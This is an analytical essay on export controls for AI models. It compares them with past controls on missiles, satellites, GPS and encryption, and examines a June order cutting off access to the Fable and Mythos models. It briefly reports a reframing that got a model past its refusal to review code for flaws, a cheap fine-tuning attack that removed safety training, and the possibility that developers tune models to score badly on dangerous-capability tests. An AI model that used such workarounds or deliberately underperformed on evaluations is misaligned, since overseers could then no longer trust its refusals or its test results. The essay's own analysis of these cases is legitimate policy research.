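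The missile regime could not stop sellers outside it, such as North Korea, which sold missiles based on Soviet designs to Iran and others. Those buyers got cruder weapons than the ones its members refused to sell, and other governments could watch the test flights and prepare.

The United States made a different choice about commercial satellites. American companies had helped China investigate failed launches of Chinese rockets, and Congress feared their advice would improve China's missiles. Congress therefore put all commercial satellites and their parts under the arms export rules from March 1999, so even a bracket with no military use might need a State Department licence.

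European companies already built satellites. One of them, now called Thales Alenia Space, advertised a line of satellites as free of parts covered by the American arms rules, and China launched one in 2007. American manufacturers lost market share, though the collapse of the telecommunications boom also hurt them. But the rules kept Chinese rockets out of much of the launch business, because most of the world's satellites still had American parts. In 2014 the US government moved most commercial satellites back to the Commerce list.

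Fear of losing access to GPS, the American satellite navigation system, was enough to make Europe and China build their own. The signal was free, but the American military ran the system and deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. European governments worried that the United States could switch it off in a crisis, and China had more reason to worry. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002 and began services in 2016. China completed worldwide coverage with BeiDou in 2020. Although no export control was involved, the United States lost the leverage that one might have given it.

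### What separates the cases

Missile controls caused longer delays than satellite controls, even though missiles and satellites use much of the same technology and both are expensive and hard to hide. Most of the advanced suppliers agreed on the missile controls. The satellite controls had no such agreement, and they covered so much ordinary equipment that they regularly burdened American companies. ASML's chipmaking machines are even easier to control than missiles because the Netherlands can stop all sales by itself.

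Officials also need to be able to describe the item they want to control. The missile regime used range and payload, which a designer can't easily disguise. BIS set a numerical threshold for chips too, but it had to change the formula after a year because Nvidia could design around it.

| Condition | EUV machines | AI chips | Missile technology | Satellites | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | One | Few | Few at first | Several | One main system |
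| Copies costly or visible | Both | Costly, but renting is hard to see | Both | Both | Both |
| Long time to a substitute | Probably over ten years | Several years | Often over ten years | Short, as Europe already made them | 14 years or more |
| Agreement among suppliers | Yes | Largely | Yes, with outsiders such as North Korea | No | Not needed |
| Definable item | Yes | Yes, after changes | Yes | Too broad | No control imposed |
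| Low cost to defenders | Mostly | Disputed | Yes | No | No control imposed |
| Result | Held so far | Scarcity, with leaks | Long delays | Lost sales, some effect on launches | Rivals built their own |

"Defenders" here means the country that imposes the control, its allies, and the companies their armed forces rely on. ASML and Nvidia both lost Chinese sales, but customers elsewhere bought nearly everything the two companies could make, so the controls have hurt them less than the satellite rules hurt American manufacturers.

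GPS met most of the conditions for an effective export control. The United States never imposed one, but Europe and China still built their own systems. China has the same reason to keep funding its own chips while BIS considers licences for the H200, because BIS can approve sales this year and refuse them next year.

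## Does the record on encryption and spyware predict failure for AI?

Controls on missile technology and chipmaking machines have lasted for years, but people who predict the fate of controls on AI models more often compare them with encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the lesson usually drawn from the 1990s, which is that export controls struggle against software that people can copy and share for almost nothing. Extended to spyware, the full argument runs like this:

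1. Once a copy of a program is abroad, foreigners can copy it from one another.
2. Even if no copy gets out, foreigners can soon build an equal product, because the methods are public.
3. Governments give way when a control costs them sales or friends.
4. AI models are like encryption programs and spyware in all these respects.
5. Therefore controls on AI models will fail too.

The conclusion depends on what counts as failure. The encryption controls did little to stop determined people from getting strong encryption, but they probably left ordinary web users abroad with weak encryption for about five years. The record therefore supports only the prediction that controls won't keep AI models from anyone for long.

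### Where the comparison holds

The point about copying applies to any file that outsiders already have, such as PGP, EternalBlue or the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model. It does not apply to a model that stays on its developer's servers, as Fable did, unless someone steals and publishes the weights.

Building a product that matches the controlled one is harder for AI than it was for encryption in the 1990s. One programmer could write PGP, but building a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power behind such models. Few companies can therefore undo a control on AI, but a single company can do so by publishing its model's weights, and Moonshot has repeatedly published weights.

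The small number of developers makes an agreement between governments conceivable. Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism* reported in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had called in technology companies to discuss export bans on their own best models. No two governments could have stopped the spread of encryption with export bans, because programmers in dozens of countries were writing it.

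The claim that governments give way is the one that best applies to AI. Italy and Israel approved spyware sales they could have refused. The United States never enforced its control on model weights, and it lifted the Fable order after 18 days. But the Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019, so governments can persist if they think the technology matters enough and they can tolerate the consequences.

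The weakest part of the argument is the claim that AI models resemble encryption programs. Some do and some don't, as the conditions that helped other export controls succeed make clear:

| Condition | Encryption program | Spyware service | Open-weight model | Closed model used over a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | No | No, dozens of vendors | Few developers, but anyone can pass on a copy | Yes |
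| Copies costly or visible | No | Partly, as customers need new exploits from the vendor | No, though large models are costly to run | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |
| Long time to a substitute | No for experts, years for ordinary users | Short, as other vendors exist | None after release | Roughly 3 to 12 months |
| Agreement among suppliers | Weak | Weak | No | No |
| Definable item | Yes, by key length | Poorly | Yes, the file | The model, yes; its dangerous answers, hardly |
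| Low cost to defenders | No | Yes, if researchers are exempt | No | Only if defenders keep access |
| Likely result of a control | Delay for people who use the default | Long delays if governments refuse together | Almost none after release | Immediate cut-off, then months of delay |

The open-weight model resembles the encryption program in nearly every row of the table. The model's developer can't recall it or keep its safeguards in place. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than 20 cents, were enough to undo a model's safety training. The method also worked on a closed model that customers could train through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI could withdraw that service.

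The closed model is much easier to control because, as the June order shows, the company that runs the servers is a chokepoint. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a warehouse that inspectors can visit, and that a cloud service has none. Users register with an e-mail address, can disguise their location and can forward answers to anyone. These are good reasons to doubt that a developer can exclude only foreigners.

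### What defenders do with the time

When BIS added model weights to the control list in 2025, it hoped to gain time to develop protections. Krikorian writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that an export control can gain time, but that time alone makes nobody safer. Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, favours open models, though his figures support both sides.

With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 flaws in a single release. By late May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, but maintainers had fixed only 97, about 6 percent. Most of the flaws did not come with working exploits. Krikorian concludes that the world is short of people to check and repair code.

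If the maintainers had fixed all 97 in one month, which is probably faster than they worked, the other 1,499 would take more than 15 months at the same rate. An open model will probably match the best closed models at writing exploits in six to twelve months. Maintainers may speed up after the first reports, and they presumably fix the most dangerous flaws first. Still, if these figures are typical, paying more maintainers could do as much good as a few more months of delay.

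Users then have to install the repairs, and attackers can use a published repair to find the flaw. Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic failings, such as missing updates and default passwords, still account for most successful break-ins. A six-month delay will not make a hospital safer if it ignores updates.

A short lead can help defenders a lot if they are ready to act. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, found a critical one in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about it, and Google says the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. A delay therefore helps most if defenders can use the model while attackers can't, but the June order cut off access to Fable and Mythos for both.

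### The security experts' letter

The weekend after the order, security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, sent an open letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. The letter had 42 signatories, including senior people at Sophos, Adobe, Zoom and Nvidia, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. Krikorian soon counted more than 80.

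The signatories accepted that the models could find flaws and write exploits. They argued that the order would weaken Western defenders without stopping attackers, because other models, including Kimi, had comparable abilities and the Chinese government probably had better models it kept secret. They disagreed about whether governments should regulate AI at all, but agreed that any control should rest on scientific evaluation and public rule-making.

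One of them, Katie Moussouris, had read the research that prompted the order because Anthropic asked her to assess it. By her account, the researchers gave Fable code that contained known flaws and others they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output by hand into scripts that tested the repairs.

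A script that tests whether a flaw has been fixed can also show how to trigger it in an unpatched copy. Moussouris concluded that Anthropic could not remove Fable's ability to write such scripts without making it worse at fixing software. The side effects of the company's new classifier partly support her conclusion.

Test results that Krikorian cites support the claim that other models were close. In a simulated network attack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 reached the end in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Ten attempts are too few to tell the two models apart, but Mythos Preview came before the models the order covered.

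The letter's main claims weaken each other. If other models were nearly as good as Fable and Mythos, defenders could switch and lost little, but if Fable and Mythos were much better, the order also kept something valuable from attackers. Defenders probably still lost more than attackers, because a bank's security team has to obey the order and may not be allowed to use a Chinese model, while a criminal can ignore both rules. But attackers also use American models, as they did with Claude in a 2025 spying campaign.

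Much of the public evidence came from people with something at stake. Many signatories worked for companies that buy or sell security tools, and Anthropic had chosen Moussouris as its reader. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic had warned for months about the hacking abilities of such models, then had to argue that its competitors' models could do much the same. The government published no evidence. The letter is convincing against an order that cuts everyone off, but most of its points would not apply to a control that let defenders keep their access.

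### Will allies go elsewhere?

After the June order, the French president said European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, concluded that allies who depend on American AI are at Washington's mercy. R Street called the order an effective advertisement for home-built alternatives. The Peterson Institute for International Economics, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, warned that improvised controls on models could help China.

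These warnings rest on a theory that Woodward and Rogoyski take from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Under this theory, a state at the centre of a network that others need can cut them off, but each time it does, they have more reason to leave. With GPS, the possibility of being cut off was reason enough.

But few countries have the chips or the money to train their own leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models, which for most countries would be Chinese, as a reserve.

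Europe took at least 14 years to replace GPS, while a company that rents its AI models can switch to a Chinese one within days, as some of OpenRouter's customers apparently did in June. A downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer's government decides, but China could still withhold the next one, so allies that had switched would depend on China's export decisions instead of America's.

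Washington has since given allies another reason to worry. British and American testers had both examined Fable before its release, according to CEPA. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted American systems secured before the companies shared new models with partners. If even Britain has to wait, less favoured allies can't rely much on a promise of access unless it is in writing. The predicted move away from American AI is plausible, but its size is not yet known because it depends on government contracts and investments that take years.

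### Can a law define a dangerous ability?

People fear that a model will help someone do a particular kind of harm, and neither key length nor training compute measures that risk.

Ordinary export law controls technology only if it is required for a listed item to achieve its controlled performance, according to SIPRI. A basic learning algorithm usually fails this test because it has many other uses. A model trained on carefully labelled radar images to guide a missile would probably meet it. A general model like Fable fits the test poorly because its developer did not build it for any listed item, but its output may still explain how to make one.

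Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests of whether AI models give out export-controlled information. The Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on arms export rules, asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled for at least one category of weapon. The testers did not build anything from the information, so some of it may have been wrong.

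The article argues that the developer is legally the exporter of such an answer, even if a user tricked the model into giving it. But an expert may need hours to decide whether one answer is controlled, and the result depends on who receives it and where. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. If each decision took two hours, a million answers would take about 1,000 years of full-time work.

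A law could instead require a review of any model that passes certain tests, for example by writing working exploits for a set share of recent browser flaws. Such tests measure dangerous abilities more directly than a count of training operations does, but a developer could tune a model to do badly on them, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. BIS chose compute as its measure in 2025 partly to avoid these problems.

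Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standard and the procedure. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. OpenAI has asked for "freedom to innovate" and for export rules that help American AI spread. Both companies sell closed models and could afford a licensing process more easily than a small competitor.

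This kind of test could probably identify which models deserve a closer look, but it could not sort lawful from unlawful answers for hundreds of millions of users. Just Security sensibly recommends focusing on the few subjects where an answer could do the most damage.

### Published weights and free speech

American export rules currently exclude published model weights, so the First Amendment would matter only if the government tried to control them. No American court appears to have decided whether weights are speech. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* says courts have protected code only when it resembles ordinary communication and what it expresses outweighs what it does.

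By that standard, weights are harder to defend as speech than Bernstein's encryption program, because nobody can read a trillion numbers and follow the idea, and most people download weights to run them. But researchers publish weights so that others can check their claims and study how a model works, and judges are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication.

Even if weights count as speech, the government could restrict them under the test in *Junger* by showing that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. It would have trouble justifying a ban on an American model weaker than one anybody could download from China. Its case would be much stronger against the first public model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Either way, a court's ruling would bind only publishers within reach of American law, and the best open models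 come from companies in China.

A right to publish would not have helped Anthropic in June, because the company wanted to keep its weights secret. Its customers might have claimed a right to receive Fable's answers, which is a separate question.

### Other ways to slow attackers down

Governments and developers have already tried several measures that are narrower than the June order or aim at a different target:

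| Measure | Effect on attackers | Cost to defenders | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for every foreigner, as in June | They lose the model at once | They lose it too | Other models, including open ones |
| Vetted customers | They need an approved accomplice | Small organizations may be left out | A dishonest or careless customer |
| Staged release to defenders | They get the ability later | Low for those served first | A rival who finds or publishes the same thing |
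| Sanctions on abusers | They lose money and suppliers after an attack | Almost none | False names, or a state's protection |
| Controls on compute | Their suppliers fall behind | Some chip buyers wait or go without | Smuggling, renting, more efficient training |

Anthropic and OpenAI were vetting customers before the June order. Techzine's *US blocks Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which gave selected users hacking versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, much as Project Glasswing gave selected users Mythos. With vetting, the developer can check an organization once instead of checking every user's passport, and can watch for misuse afterwards. But the volunteers who maintain open-source software may be the least able to get through vetting. SAN reports that the government also approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one. If officials choose customers without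 published criteria, they can favour friends over defenders.

Staged release gives defenders access first and everyone else later. A test of a similar approach, with research results instead of a model, began on 5 December 2026. That day, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and decided not to publish their methods. Newer encryption, designed to resist quantum computers, does not share the weaknesses, and both companies plan to move their own systems to it in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

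Three days earlier, the NSA had called for everyone to upgrade faster, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (KIberblick, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the agency had also privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Neither the companies nor the NSA confirmed or denied this, and no export order on the models or the findings has become public. The reported request resembles the NSA's voluntary scheme of 1980 for reviewing research papers.

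This delay has a clear purpose, because everyone knows what to do with the time, but it may be short. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that other laboratories could make the same discoveries, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. The NSA could also have its own reasons to want the details kept secret, because it eavesdrops.

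Sanctions punish what a person did, so no one has to define a dangerous model. They could reach a criminal who uses open weights, which no licence can. But governments can impose them only after the harm has happened and investigators have identified the attacker. Sanctions hurt Intellexa much more than they would hurt a state intelligence service, because Intellexa was a business that needed banks and customers.

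Controls on compute can slow rival developers, even ones that plan to publish their weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues for such controls and compares keeping advanced chips and weights from terrorists with keeping nuclear material from them. Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, both had business interests in AI.

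Gomes accepts that hardware is the best place to intervene but expects that simply denying access would push people towards smugglers and unsupervised computers. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. He would rather let people have models and build chips that can verifiably report what they are running, so that inspectors could detect a large, undeclared training run. Millions of chips already in use lack this ability, and an inspector who can see what a chip is doing may also be able to spy on its owner. The checks would also miss small models running on ordinary computers.
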